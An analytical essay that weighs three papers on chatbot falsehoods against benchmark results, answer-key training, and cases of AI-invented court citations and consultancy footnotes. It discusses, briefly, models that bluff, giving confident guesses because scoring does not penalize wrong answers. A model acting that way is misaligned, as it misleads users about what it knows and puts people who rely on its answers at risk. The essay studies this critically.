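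OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. A scoreboard that counts only right answers ranks the older model higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

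Kalai and colleagues keep the word "hallucination", but they compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam, and Hicks and colleagues use a student who hasn't done the reading as an example of a bullshitter. The two papers differ over whether bluffing is inherent to the language model. If it comes from how models are scored, developers can reduce it without replacing the language model.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it answered roughly 22% of the questions wrong.

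A low rate of false answers can mean little by itself, because a model that knows little can still score well by declining to answer. In a slightly earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

These results aren't directly comparable with those from TruthfulQA, the 2021 test that Hannigan and colleagues cite, because TruthfulQA used questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, whereas AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts from many professional fields. But even a good chatbot produces enough fluent falsehoods to cause problems for a careless user.

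### Problems with an answer key

In 2024 Hicks and colleagues doubted that search tools or training in step-by-step reasoning would fix ChatGPT's inaccuracy. Since then developers have made heavy use of a kind of training that the 2024 paper doesn't discuss. They give a model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and let it write out long attempts. A program then rewards the model if its final answer matches the correct one or its code passes tests, so the reward doesn't depend on a human rater finding the answer convincing.

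Models have become much better at this sort of problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Each had an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Without web search it got 46. Each model was run only once, so small differences mean little.

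Hicks and colleagues expected a chatbot to use outside tools mainly to make its text more convincing. Astra's results don't seem to fit that expectation. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answers matched and were right. If Astra had merely produced what a physicist would probably have written, there would be no particular reason for its answers to differ from the experts' exactly where the experts were wrong.

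Weaker models made parrot-like mistakes. When a problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results by known methods. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve the problems, so the answers may have leaked. The test covers only questions that have a definite answer, where there is little reason for a model to output "I don't know."

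Even a perfect score would not refute Hicks and colleagues, who allow that a bullshitter may often be right, or Bender, who says she isn't making a prediction. But it would cast doubt on the octopus story, which was supposed to show that a system trained on form alone would fail at unfamiliar tasks. Bender could answer that a model that runs code and reads the results has more information than the octopus did.

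The training is a bigger problem for Hicks and colleagues' argument than the score is. Their argument depends on the premise that developers design chatbots to be convincing rather than accurate. That premise is false of training with an answer key, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Such training can reward a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues identify, but a model that guesses in order to be right is not indifferent to whether its answer is correct.

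The premise is still somewhat plausible for subjects with no answer key, such as business strategy, character references or the merits of a used car. On these subjects, developers depend more on people's ratings, and people can like an answer that is false. So the same chatbot may deserve the word "bullshitter" on one subject and not on another, which Hicks and colleagues' account doesn't allow for. They did say that a system trained in step-by-step reasoning might no longer be a large language model but "some broader form of AI". In that case, their conclusion would still hold for the ChatGPT they wrote about, but it would no longer cover many of the chatbots people use now.

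## The three remedies and the evidence from working life

Chatbots still give false answers, and each paper's remedy is for a different group to carry out. Bender and colleagues address developers before they build a model. Hicks and colleagues address anyone who talks about chatbots, including journalists and policymakers. Hannigan and colleagues address the organizations and staff who use the finished model.

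### Decisions before a model exists

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers weigh a model's environmental impact and financial cost before they start, and ask who will bear them. They want developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much training data as that budget covers, because biases in undocumented data are very hard to find. They also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out the likely causes while it can still change the plan.

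The advice in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" most relevant to chatbots is about imitation. The paper calls work on synthetic human behavior a "bright line" in ethical AI development. It asks for caution rather than a ban, saying developers need to understand the effects of such work on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

Documenting the training data would do little to stop a model from inventing facts. A model trained on carefully documented text would still guess strangers' birthdays if its developers rewarded guessing. The advice about imitating people might help more, since users would probably be warier of a program that didn't write like a person. But most employers can't follow any of this advice directly, because they buy a model after someone else has chosen the data. At most, they can ask the supplier what the data contains.

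### Dropping the word "hallucination"

Hicks and colleagues want people to say "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They say "hallucination" suggests that a chatbot misperceives the world and only needs better sources, and that the word makes software sound human, which feeds hype and needless alarm. Someone who thinks of errors as occasional hallucinations will also assume that when the chatbot is right, it is reporting what it knows.

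Hicks and his colleagues take another reason to avoid "hallucination" from Benj Edwards, a journalist who prefers "confabulation": the word lets a company blame its model for errors. The danger is real, but "bullshit" doesn't remove it. "ChatGPT bullshitted me" is as good an excuse as "ChatGPT hallucinated", and it makes the program sound even more like a person. "Botshit" is better because it always implicates a user. Hannigan and colleagues also show that a writer can keep the word "hallucination" and still hold the user responsible.

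The argument about better sources is weaker now that some models do well with search tools and code. The rest of the case depends on the assumption that people who hear a different word will behave differently. Hicks and colleagues argue for this but offer no experiment. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of office workers the same chatbot answers, warning one group about "hallucinations" and the other about "bullshit", and counting the errors each group catches. The blunter word might make people more careful, or it might make them careless, since someone who believes that every answer is bullshit has no reason to check one more closely than another.

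### Two questions and four kinds of task

Hannigan and colleagues give the most practical advice. They borrow from risk management, where people ask how much damage a failure would do and how likely they are to notice it in time. They advise chatbot users to ask how much the truth of the answer matters to the task and how easily someone can check it. Truth matters a great deal in equipment maintenance or patient care, and much less in brainstorming. A dictionary definition takes seconds to check, an analysis of a competitor may take weeks, and nobody can yet check a forecast of what accounting will look like in ten years.

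The two answers together give four "modes" of chatbot work, each with its own main risk.

| Mode | Importance of truth | Checking | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | Crucial | Hard | A large investment in an unfamiliar industry | Miscalibration |
| Automated | Crucial | Easy | Pre-approval of bank loans | Routinization |
| Augmented | Unimportant | Hard | Ideas at the start of a project | Ignorance |
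| Autonomous | Unimportant | Easy | Routine customer inquiries | Black boxing |

The abstract of Hannigan and colleagues' published article lists the modes and risks in different orders, so a reader who pairs them in the order listed will get three of the four wrong.

Miscalibration means trusting the chatbot too much or too little. Hannigan and colleagues advise keeping a record of how often its answers are right, and committing to a decision in stages as the facts become clearer. Routinization means the people who oversee the work stop paying attention, or "fall asleep at the wheel". The suggested remedy is to have them occasionally do some of the work by hand, even when they don't need to.

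Black boxing means that users don't know how the chatbot works and so don't know its limits. Employers can require them to learn how it works, although Hannigan and colleagues note that leaving some of it unexplained may also stop staff from gaming the system.

Ignorance includes missing a chatbot's useful suggestions as well as its harmful ones. A manager may reject a good idea because it came from a machine. Hannigan and colleagues propose hiding the idea's source, or even "personifying" the chatbot's contribution, so that managers take it as seriously as an expert's. This is bad advice by the standards of both other papers. It deliberately creates the illusion of an author that Bender and colleagues warn about. A manager who doesn't know an idea came from a chatbot also can't tell which of the four modes applies.

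Besides the advice for each mode, Hannigan and colleagues propose general guardrails:

- Technical guardrails include fact-checking modules, training on trusted sources, flags on doubtful answers and up-to-date data. The automated and autonomous modes need the strongest ones, because people are less involved.
- Organizational guardrails include a code of conduct, training in what chatbots can do and how to prompt them, and regular audits. When botshit does get through, staff should disclose it so that the organization can learn from it.
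- User guardrails are habits such as questioning answers, comparing them with other sources and speaking up about doubts. The authenticated mode calls for the most suspicion, and the augmented mode for a more open mind.

This advice is sensible. Hannigan and colleagues derived it from earlier research on risk and workplace bullshit, but they didn't test whether people who follow it produce less botshit.

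Some of their examples are also debatable. They treat truth as relatively unimportant in routine customer inquiries, but a customer who asks whether a ticket is refundable needs the right answer. In slides from 2023, Bender set narrower conditions for using synthetic text: only the form of the language should matter, not its content; its fluency shouldn't mislead anyone; and it should be possible to find and filter out biased or hateful material. Brainstorming might meet these conditions, but answering customers' questions and assessing loans would not.

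### A loan application

In the loan example, a chatbot analyzes a bank's loan applications and pre-approves some of them. The decision matters, especially if the loan is large, and the bank has plenty of records to check the chatbot's statements against. Hannigan and colleagues therefore class this as automated work and say a trained banker must check and approve each result.

Suppose the chatbot gets something wrong in 20 of 1,000 applications and the banker catches 90% of these errors, so that 2 get through. The bank then installs a better model, which makes only 5 errors. But after months of reading correct summaries, the banker skims them and catches only 40% of the errors, so 3 get through, and the bank is slightly worse off with the more accurate chatbot. These numbers are invented, but they show why routinization could become more of a problem as models improve.

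Bender and colleagues would also ask about bias. Every statement in the chatbot's analysis could be true while its recommendations still favored applicants from some neighborhoods over others. A banker who checks one file at a time wouldn't notice. The bank would have to compare outcomes across groups of applicants and ask what the developers trained the model on. Hannigan and colleagues' two questions don't cover bias, because they concern only whether the chatbot's answers are true.

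Hicks and colleagues would tell the banker not to take a run of correct summaries as a sign that the chatbot is trying to describe the file. This is a useful warning against skimming, but it is in some tension with the advice to keep a record of the chatbot's accuracy, and the record is the better guide. If the chatbot has been right about income in 998 of 1,000 similar files, the banker has learned something about how reliable its next answer will be, whether or not the chatbot cares about the truth.

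### Invented citations in court

*ChatGPT is bullshit* and *Beware of Botshit* both mention two New York lawyers who filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a Free Law Project guide by Nadia Hicks (2026), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *Beware of Botshit* would class this as automated work, because the truth was crucial and anyone with access to a legal database could have looked the cases up. Its advice would have been to check them, as lawyers are already supposed to do.

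Many people have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about it. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, the database held 2,334 cases by November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

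The fall may be smaller than it looks. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the current total leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older cases, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

We also can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material, so the database omits everything that judges missed. In a survey that Nadia Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, the law students who spend a summer at a firm, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while cases fall, lawyers may well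 be making fewer of these mistakes per filing. But most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom the survey didn't cover.

The British figures show a similar pattern. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, provisionally assigned 64% of his 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that they don't show which group makes more errors. He knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025, and writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

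The organizational guardrails that Hannigan and colleagues propose assume that the user has an employer. Someone fighting an eviction alone has no code of conduct or training course, and may be using a chatbot because a lawyer costs too much. That person also has a harder time checking answers, because verification depends on the user's skills and access to sources as well as on the question. The same task can therefore be automated work for a lawyer and authenticated work for the tenant. Free tools that look up citations could help these users more than a change of vocabulary.

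Lawyers do have rules and training, including court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and courses, but Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that false citations have persisted. The measures may still have reduced the number of false citations.

There is better evidence on one technical guardrail, which is to give the chatbot trusted documents to consult before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools have changed since, but the result is a reason to keep a human check as well. One US state has amended its court rules to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Courts might also check citations themselves, and *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically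 verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers using software to do this.

Court cases also give a skewed picture of AI's errors. A made-up case is about the easiest error to prove, because the opposing lawyer can search for it and find nothing. Nadia Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that hurt the client. Those are harder to detect and less likely to end up in a database, so the failures people hear about come mostly from tasks where checking was easy.

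### Consultants and their footnotes

Hannigan and colleagues' other main example comes from Australia, where a Senate inquiry in 2023 received a document containing unchecked material from Google's chatbot Bard. The document accused companies of involvement in scandals that had never happened and named people who had never worked for them. KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, complained.

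Three years later, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG itself withdrew a report on AI agents after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that the report's claims about their use of AI were wrong or misleading. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, blamed hallucinations.

GPTZero also found fake footnotes and made-up sources in four reports by PwC, and the Financial Times verified the errors. Constantin recounts in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026) that one footnote linked to an article that didn't mention the survey it was supposed to support. Another contained a web address with a tag showing that the link had come from ChatGPT. Someone had therefore used ChatGPT to find a source, though this doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the report.

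In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the US$290,000 that the government had paid for a report, Paoli (2025) reported for Fortune. The report, written for the employment department, cited papers that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Rudge, the academic who spotted the errors, told reporters that the quotation was worse than the invented papers because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report, according to Newsday. Deloitte admitted using AI in the report but maintained that its findings still stood (Paoli, 2025). A month after agreeing to the refund, Deloitte faced allegations that it had cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a health report for a Canadian province.

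If the findings stood without the false references, those references were there mainly to make the report look well researched. That is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit, and the people who published the report are better candidates for the word than the chatbot. But they may just have trusted the chatbot and been in a hurry. The finished report doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether Deloitte had no rule about checking references or had one that somebody skipped. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the guardrails would have helped.

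Careless AI output that stays inside a company rarely makes the news, so the best evidence of it comes from surveys. In 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp popularized the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, and 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance.

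These figures reflect what people believed about their colleagues' work, some of which may just have been sloppy human work. Workslop also differs from botshit, which requires a falsehood or at least the risk of one. An entirely true memo can still be workslop if it gives the reader nothing to act on.

### Who is to blame

In the New York and Australian cases, the chatbots' users, not their makers, faced the consequences. Hannigan and colleagues would approve, since they say an organization can't simply point to an algorithm when something goes wrong. Hicks and colleagues partly agree, since they count the careless user as a bullshitter, but they also worry about companies that shift the blame to the model. Bender and colleagues would look first at the developers who chose to build a machine that writes like a person. These views are compatible, because a lawyer can be at fault for not checking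 a chatbot's output while the company is also at fault for selling a product that encourages people not to check.

Blaming the user is harder when the user had good reason to trust the source. Charlotin lists a California case, *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.
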